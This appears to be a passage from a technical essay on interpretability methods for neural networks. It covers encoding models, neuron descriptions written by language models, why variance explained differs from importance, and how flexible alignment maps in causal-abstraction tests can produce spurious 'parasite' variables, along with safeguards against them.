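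They also propose that GPT-J adds by rotating the circles for *a* and *b*, like the hand of a clock, to get the circles for *a* + *b*. At the end of the prompt, a helix for *a* + *b* with only nine functions sometimes worked better than 27 principal components. They then wrote an encoding model for each of the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, using waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with these predictions gave about 75% of the performance obtained with the real inputs. They could not find the step that combines the two helices, so the evidence is better for how GPT-J represents numbers than for how it adds them.

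### Descriptions in words

A hypothesis about a neuron can be written in ordinary language. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and others at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short description of what makes a neuron in GPT-2 XL active. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and some text, and had it predict the neuron's activation at each word. They scored the description mainly by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This procedure is an encoding model in which a language model performs the nonlinear step from text to feature. As another test, they replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones.

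GPT-2 XL has 307,200 such neurons, and the descriptions scored at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of them, or about 0.3%. A low score could mean that the description was bad, that GPT-4 was bad at applying it, or that no short description of the neuron exists.

A high score can mislead too, if the test texts are too similar. Suppose a neuron responds only to "Monday", but its description is "responds to days of the week". If the texts mention Monday and no other day, the description predicts the neuron's activations perfectly. In texts where one word in a hundred is a day and all seven are equally common, the correlation drops to 0.38. Testing only on texts that activate the neuron strongly would therefore favour descriptions that are too broad.

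Methods from 2025 and 2026 describe a whole layer's activations instead of one neuron's. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model turns an activation vector into text, and a second turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so explained variance is the natural score. Unlike fitting a helix, this method doesn't require the researcher to guess the variables in advance.

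But a good reconstruction doesn't show that the text is true. The two models could develop a private code, in which the choice of words or punctuation carries information that a human reader wouldn't notice. Researchers can check for this by paraphrasing the text and seeing whether the second model can still rebuild the vector. The text could also contain a false statement that the second model ignores, so the error wouldn't make the reconstruction worse.

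An accurate statement may add very little to a description's score. Suppose a description explains 80% of the variance and includes the claim that the user is lying. Removing that claim might lower the score only to 79%, even though the claim may be what the researcher most needs to know. A more direct test is to change the claim to say that the user is honest, rebuild the vector from the edited description, insert it into the network and see whether the model now treats the user as honest.

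### Variance and importance

Every method in this section is limited because how much variance a variable explains can be very different from how much the network relies on it.

Imagine a layer with three units that respond to coloured shapes. The first responds with 3*a* and the second with *b*, where *a* is colour and *b* is shape, each coded as 1 or −1 as before. The third responds with 5*n*, where *n* is 1 if the shape is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The network answers questions about colour from the sign of the first unit and questions about shape from the sign of the second. It ignores the third. If a researcher replaces the layer's activations with predictions from various hypotheses, the results are:

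| Variables in the hypothesis | Variance explained | Colour answers correct | Shape answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 71% | 50% | 50% |
| Colour and side | 97% | 100% | 50% |
| Colour and shape | 29% | 100% | 100% |

Only the hypothesis with the lowest R² preserves everything the network does, while the one that explains 97% of the variance does not preserve the network's ability to recognise shapes.

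Real networks can develop similar imbalances without anyone building them in. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to report an easy feature, the value of a particular input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two features were unrelated, and by the end of training the networks got both right every time on new lists.

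The researchers then used each variable to predict the activations in the last layer before the output, fitting the regression on one set of lists and scoring it on another. According to *Representation Biases*, the easy variable explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two distinct clusters for the easy variable and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone who saw only that plot could conclude that the network just copied one of its inputs.

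The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy variable first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained it on the hard variable first, the gap shrank but didn't disappear. Another reason is that a network can compute a hard variable in several ways. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, for instance, it could combine "at least one is on" with "not both are on", or it could detect "only the first" and "only the second" separately. These methods produce different activations, and a regression on the final yes-or-no answer misses much of that activity.

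To account for this, the researchers gave the regression a separate feature for each of the 16 possible combinations of the four inputs. This eliminated the gap in networks that had learned the hard variable first, but the gap remained large in networks that had learned both variables together. The low R² therefore came partly from using the wrong functional form.

Networks don't always represent simpler variables more strongly. In one experiment, ResNets, a type of image-recognition network, represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. How strongly a network represented a variable also depended on when it had to report that variable. So no simple correction would turn R² into a measure of a variable's importance.

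The weakly represented variable affected the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the predicted activations when a variable was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This could reverse all the network's answers about either variable without affecting its answers about the other, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard variable took a much smaller change than reversing those about the easy one.

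### Does the substitution test solve the problem?

Inserting the predicted activations into the network solves part of this problem. In the example with three units, the hypothesis that they encode colour and side fails when someone inserts its predictions and asks about shape. The test also shows that side doesn't affect the answers, even though it accounts for most of the variance. R² alone could not reveal either the failure or the irrelevance of side.

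But the researcher has to ask about shape, because a hypothesis containing only colour would pass if every question were about colour. In a real case, the helix looked nearly complete for addition but much less so for multiplication by 1.5. Researchers can test everything that a small network with two outputs does. A language model has far too many abilities for that, so passing the test supports a claim only about the tasks researchers tried. For this reason, *Representation Biases* recommends putting much more effort into describing a system's behaviour completely.

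Researchers also tend to intervene on variables they have already found, often with regression or principal components. If those methods miss a variable with little variance, nobody will think to intervene on it. A strong intervention can also hide other mechanisms by overwhelming them. Engels and colleagues set everything outside the circle to its average to stop backup copies of the day from interfering. Their result shows that the circle is enough for the model to calculate a new answer when the rest of the activity is held constant, but not that the model normally relies on the circle alone.

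A failed substitution is ambiguous too. The hypothesis may lack a variable that the network uses, or it may have the right variables but predict them slightly inaccurately. Small errors can also produce combinations of activity that never occur naturally, and later layers may respond to these abnormally. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers can add random errors of the same size to the real activations and insert those instead. If the network performs well with those errors but not with the predicted activations, inaccuracy alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

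Finally, substitution doesn't remove the feature fallacy. If two hypotheses predict the same activations for every input, as the original and rotated features for coloured shapes did, inserting either set of predictions will have the same effect on the network, whatever the researchers call the variables.

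## Which alignment maps should causal tests of networks allow?

The substitution test inserts activations that a hypothesis predicts, but another causal test uses activations from the network itself. Researchers run the network on a second input and copy into the original run only the part of the activations that supposedly holds one variable. They find that part with an alignment map, a function that re-expresses the activations so that separate pieces can stand for separate variables. The test misses variables that the network uses if the map is too strict, and it can find variables that the network doesn't use if the map is too flexible.

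### Swapping one variable

Geiger and colleagues explain causal abstraction using a task with four symbols in two pairs. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every change to the algorithm's variables has a corresponding change in the network that affects the output in the same way.

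In a small network that they describe, the symbols are numbers, and the first layer has four units. The units compute *x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₂ − *x*₁, *x*₃ − *x*₄ and *x*₄ − *x*₃, with negative values set to zero. The first two units are both zero if the first pair matches, and otherwise one of them is positive, so together they hold the result for that pair. An interchange intervention tests this by running the network on a "base" input but giving those two units the values they have on a "source" input:

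| | Symbols | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 1, 0 | match | differ | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | differ | match | no |
| Base after the swap | – | differ | differ | yes |

Neither input gets a "yes" by itself, so the network passes only if the swap changes the result for the first pair but not the second. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

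Trained networks seldom represent their variables in separate units. Let *u* be 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, let *v* be the same for the second pair, and suppose a layer's two units respond with (*u* + *v*)/√2 and (*u* − *v*)/√2. The activations are then (0, 1.41) for the base and (0, −1.41) for the source. Swapping the first unit changes nothing, and swapping the second turns the base into the source, so the answer stays "no" both times. An alignment map makes it possible to swap *u* alone, by rotating the activations to recover *u* and *v* and reversing the rotation after the swap. The result is (−1.41, 0), which means neither pair matches, and the network answers "yes".

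Distributed alignment search trains such a map to make as many swaps as possible give the predicted answer, while keeping the network's weights fixed. In 2024, Geiger and others applied this method to a network trained on the pairs task. They couldn't match the algorithm to groups of individual units, but they could after rotating the network's activations.

### Any algorithm fits any network

The training rewards a map for producing the right outputs, whether the network or the map does the work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

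1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one unit in each layer to spare.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

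The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs, which are the swaps that researchers normally test.

The proof in effect builds a lookup table into the map. Suppose the symbols in the pairs task can only be 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible inputs. Number the inputs, and let the map re-express each one's activations as its number repeated, so that input 3 becomes (3, 3) and input 8 becomes (8, 8). The first coordinate is supposed to hold the result for the first pair. Swapping it from input 3 into input 8 gives (3, 8), which no real input produces. The map can therefore turn (3, 8) back into any activations that real inputs don't use, including some that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. There are 240 such combinations, and the map stores an answer for each. This construction doesn't depend on how the network performs the task, so another algorithm with the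 same final answers would pass too.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, ignoring rounding. In a small trained network, they checked 1.28 million random inputs and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models because the last layer may be unable to make some words the top choice, but this seems rare.

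The theorem resembles the argument that a perfect probe reveals nothing specific about BERT because BERT's vectors identify the sentence. Many researchers turned from probes to interventions partly to escape such problems, but interventions have them too when the alignment maps are unrestricted.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it. To test this in practice, Sutter, Minder and colleagues compared individual units, rotations and a flexible map made from an invertible neural network.

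The first experiment used a three-layer network trained on the pairs task, with each symbol represented by four numbers. When the alignment map was limited to rotations, the accuracy of the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which appears to show where the network combines its two results. But with the flexible map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. A flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy in a network with random weights.

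Another algorithm copies the first symbol and then computes the answer in one step. Its accuracy stayed around 50% even with the flexible map. The map could fit over 99% of the swaps with 1,000 training examples, but at most 55% with 1.28 million. The researchers concluded that their map probably lacked the capacity for the complicated function that the proof describes.

The researchers also tested the approach on language models from the Pythia suite, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task, called indirect object identification, was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.

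With random weights, models of every size reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. These models can't do the task, so they violate the theorem's fifth assumption and the theorem doesn't cover them. Fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learn the task either, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, though less accurately than with their untrained versions.

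We can therefore learn almost nothing about the network from the flexible map's final accuracy, but we can learn something from how complex the map needs to be. The largest model began to do the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was close to perfect at every step, including before training, and so was a four-layer map, except for a dip around step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Rotations were close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

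This pattern suggests that training makes the variable easier to reach, and that the fully trained model represents it roughly linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues shared that intuition but couldn't justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

The flexible map also failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences. It had worked on new sentences with names from the training set, so an ordinary held-out test set wouldn't have revealed the problem.

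### How a linear map can invent a variable

Allowing only linear maps would rule out arbitrary lookup tables, but it would also miss variables that networks represent non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues give the example of small recurrent networks, studied by Csordás and others, that store a sequence of symbols in layers like an onion's. A vector's direction encodes the symbol, and its size encodes the symbol's place in the sequence. As of 2025, though, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable with a causal role that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly.

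The more serious objection is that linear maps can find variables that don't exist. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model is given an extra unit that records whether the subject is male or female. Nothing reads this unit, so the model behaves exactly as before. The thought experiment then tests a false algorithm, in which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones.

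Here is a version with numbers. Unit 1 is the unused one, with −1 for male and 1 for female. Unit 2 is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and it controls the verb. All the test sentences have singular subjects, such as "the man" or "the woman". Let the alignment map produce these two variables:

*z*₁ = gender

*z*₂ = number − gender

The map is linear and invertible. With "the man" as the base, *z*₂ is −1 − (−1) = 0. Swapping in *z*₁ from "the woman" raises gender to 1 and keeps *z*₂ at 0, which forces number up to 1 as well:

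| Activations | Gender unit | Number unit | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −1 | is |
| "The woman" | 1 | −1 | is |
| "The man" with *z*₁ from "the woman" | 1 | 1 | are |

In the other direction, the number unit falls to −3 and the verb stays singular. Swaps between subjects of the same gender change nothing. The false algorithm therefore gets a perfect score, although gender has no effect on verbs in this model.

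Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. They proved that an invertible linear map can always make this link if both directions exist and aren't parallel, and if inputs in the same class are close enough together along the first direction. How close they must be depends on how far the inputs are from the point at which the output changes, because a swap between inputs in the same class mustn't change the answer.

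Rotations are less prone to this problem but can still have it. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, whereas a linear map can read from one direction and write to another. In the example, a rotation can raise the number unit to at most 0, which is on the boundary. But if the gender unit had values of −3 and 3, a rotation by 45 degrees would raise the number unit to 2 and make the verb plural. A second theorem gives the general conditions under which a rotation can do this, mainly that the separating signal is strong compared with the steering signal.

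### Gender, carrying and film reviews

To look for parasite features in real models, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated all the activations, then applied another linear transformation to just two of the resulting dimensions. The researchers swapped the first of those two dimensions.

For the false rule about gender and verbs, they trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. They measured how much a swap raised the probability of the verb form that the rule predicts, relative to the other form. In Pythia-1B, the new maps had strong effects across layers, stronger than those of rotations. The same was true of Qwen2-1.5B, where a swap in the best layer raised the relative probability about 17-fold with the new maps and 8-fold with rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, the increase was about 12-fold with the new maps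 and 13-fold with rotations. Since the rule is false, restricting the search to rotations did not prevent a misleading result in that model.

Unlike that rule, which nobody would seriously propose, the second case was a plausible hypothesis from a 2025 benchmark. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the ones column to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B does this too, replacing its carry with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change its answer from 91 to 81. The model adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Researchers hadn't been able to find a carry variable in it with rotations, but they could with the slightly more flexible maps.

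Two checks suggest that this variable was a parasite. First, the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map had found in the best layer. The model's accuracy on sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model hardly needed the map's two dimensions to add, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Second, they trained maps for false versions of the algorithm, in which the carry changes the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. By the same standard, Llama would also count as implementing an algorithm in which the carry adds 7. A high score with these maps is therefore no evidence that the model has a carry variable, though the researchers note that it may still have one in non-linear form.

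A third case shows that testing on new words is not a sufficient safeguard. Llama 3.1 8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether the sentiment was positive. The researchers trained a map so that the subject's topic, food or entertainment, controlled the judgement. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new, a swap made the intended label about 37 times as probable relative to the other one. New names had exposed the flexible map in the earlier experiment, but new words didn't expose this parasitic map because the model's activations separate food from entertainment, and the link therefore carries over to words that weren't in the map's training data.

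### A dispute over unused directions

Researchers had already argued about a similar problem. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) described an illusion that combines a "disconnected" direction with a "dormant" one. The disconnected direction varies with the variable of interest but has no effect on the output. The dormant one barely changes on normal inputs but would affect the output if it did. Swapping activations along a direction between the two picks up the variable's value from the disconnected direction and changes the output through the dormant one. Using more dimensions doesn't prevent this, because a larger subspace can contain the same pair plus directions that hardly vary.

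Wu and others replied in 2024 that a swap can be faithful to the network even if it uses a direction that later layers ignore. Suppose a network writes a variable equally into two units, and later layers read only the second. The direction that best matches what the network wrote includes the unread unit, but this doesn't make it an illusion.

That reply is reasonable when both directions concern the same variable, but much less convincing for parasite features, which join two different variables. In these features, the separating direction may be used elsewhere in the model, and the steering direction may be active on normal inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues count the earlier illusions as a special case of the illusions they describe.

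A weakness of their definition is that it requires the two directions to be causally independent, a condition they define only informally. Independence is easy to accept for gender and verb number, because English verbs don't depend on gender, but it is harder to judge for addition, where a carry ought to affect the tens digit. The removal test and the false algorithms therefore matter a great deal for addition.

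### Safeguards from neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same choice when they fit maps between models and brains, and their practice suggests several safeguards. Researchers have tried some of them on alignment maps, while the case for others is so far an inference:

| Safeguard | Status for alignment maps |
|---|---|
| Run untrained networks as controls | Tested: exposed flexible maps |
| Run false algorithms as controls | Tested: exposed linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations |
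| Test on new names or words | Tested: exposed a flexible map, missed a parasite |
| Report accuracy against map complexity | Tested: changed with training, but gives no cut-off |
| Fix the family of maps beforehand | Inference |
| Calibrate on networks with a known mechanism | Inference |
| Require the variables to predict activations | Inference |

Testing an untrained network measures how much the map can do alone, but it can miss a parasite feature, which may depend on directions that only training creates. Testing a false algorithm on the trained network complements this control. It works like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes, which Arora and others adapted to causal tests in 2024. The best false algorithms are close to the hypothesis, such as one with a carry worth seven when the hypothesis has a carry worth ten. The true and false algorithms may both score high, so the useful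 measure is the gap between their scores.

Fixing the family of maps in advance prevents a subtler kind of overfitting. If rotations fail and the researcher tries more flexible maps until one succeeds, that success is weaker evidence than if the family had been chosen at the start. The search for a carry variable followed this pattern. Sutter, Yao and colleagues still recommend more flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check whether the result is parasitic.

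Researchers could choose the family of alignment maps by calibration, as Thobani and colleagues did with animals and copies of AlexNet. For causal tests, they could build some networks that use a given algorithm and others that get the same answers differently, then choose the strictest family that gives high accuracy for the first group and check that it gives low accuracy for the second. Copies that differ only in their random starting weights would be less suitable, because they may not have learned the same algorithm. The best family for small, purpose-built networks may still be wrong for a large language model.

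Another option is to limit how much a map can stretch the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the map between a given network and algorithm isn't unique, and defines representations using linear maps that never lengthen a vector. Such a limit would stop an alignment map from amplifying a weak separating signal into a strong steering one. But if the map and its inverse both had to obey it, only rotations and reflections would be allowed, and those can still find parasites when the separating signal is strong.

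### Do the variables predict the activations?

The last safeguard in the table is to insert an encoding model's predictions into the network. In the invented example, an encoding model with gender as its only feature predicts activations of (−1, −1) for male subjects and (1, −1) for female ones. If we insert the prediction for female subjects, the verb stays singular, whereas under the false algorithm it should become plural. So the substitution test rejects a hypothesis that passes every interchange intervention. It can do this because regression is fitted to the activations that go with gender in real sentences, while a trained alignment map can change the number unit in whatever way makes the interventions succeed.

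Checking only that the swapped activations look natural would not have worked, because the swap produces (1, 1), which the model would also have for "the women". Grant and others have warned about interventions that push a network into states it never normally reaches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that a parasite feature may instead put the network in a normal state that doesn't correspond to the inputs being tested.

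Reversing the direction of prediction isn't a safeguard by itself. In the lookup-table map, each coordinate identifies the input, so a flexible function of that coordinate can predict every activation in the sample. A saturated linear model, with one feature per input, also fits any sample perfectly, even if the network is untrained and the algorithm is nonsense.

The requirement works only if the features are the algorithm's own variables and the test uses inputs left out of the fit. In the task with names, the variable has two values, ABAB and ABBA. An encoding model based only on this variable can predict just two patterns of activity, so it can't identify individual sentences. Researchers shouldn't demand a high R² from it, since a variable that explains little variance may still be important. They should instead test whether inserting the difference between the two predicted patterns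 changes the network's answer as it would in the algorithm.

This check still has the limits of any substitution test, and correlated features can mislead it as they do other encoding models.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger and colleagues instead accept most of the triviality theorem. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive definition, physical systems implement computations far too easily. They argue that if a suitable map exists, a person who had it could control the network by changing the algorithm's variables. They are willing to call this implementation, even for a strange map, but they deny that every such claim explains the network's behaviour.

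One example is a circuit for the pairs task with two intermediate variables. One records whether the first pair matches, and the other holds the final answer. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but this can be calculated from the other two. A flexible enough map therefore lets the circuit count as implementing the obvious algorithm, which checks each pair and compares the results, though many people would say the circuit doesn't really work that way.

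Geiger and colleagues relate that intuition to what makes a good explanation. Besides explaining the behaviour they have already seen, researchers usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs, after more training, or on a task that nobody has defined precisely. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by using the obvious algorithm, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too. A map that exploits accidents of the original inputs gives no reason to expect this kind of generalisation. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task.

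Prediction of this kind would quickly show that the rule about gender and verbs is wrong, because the model doesn't write "the woman are". It helps less with addition, because an algorithm that carries gives the same sums as one that adds in some other way. Testing the model on new sums would distinguish them only if the model made informative mistakes.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between a network and an algorithm under all corresponding interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own block of the network. But if researchers may re-express the activations first, even this definition doesn't exclude parasites, since *z*₁ and *z*₂ in the invented example are separate blocks.

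Geiger and colleagues don't name one correct family of maps. They expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from one set of tasks to another.
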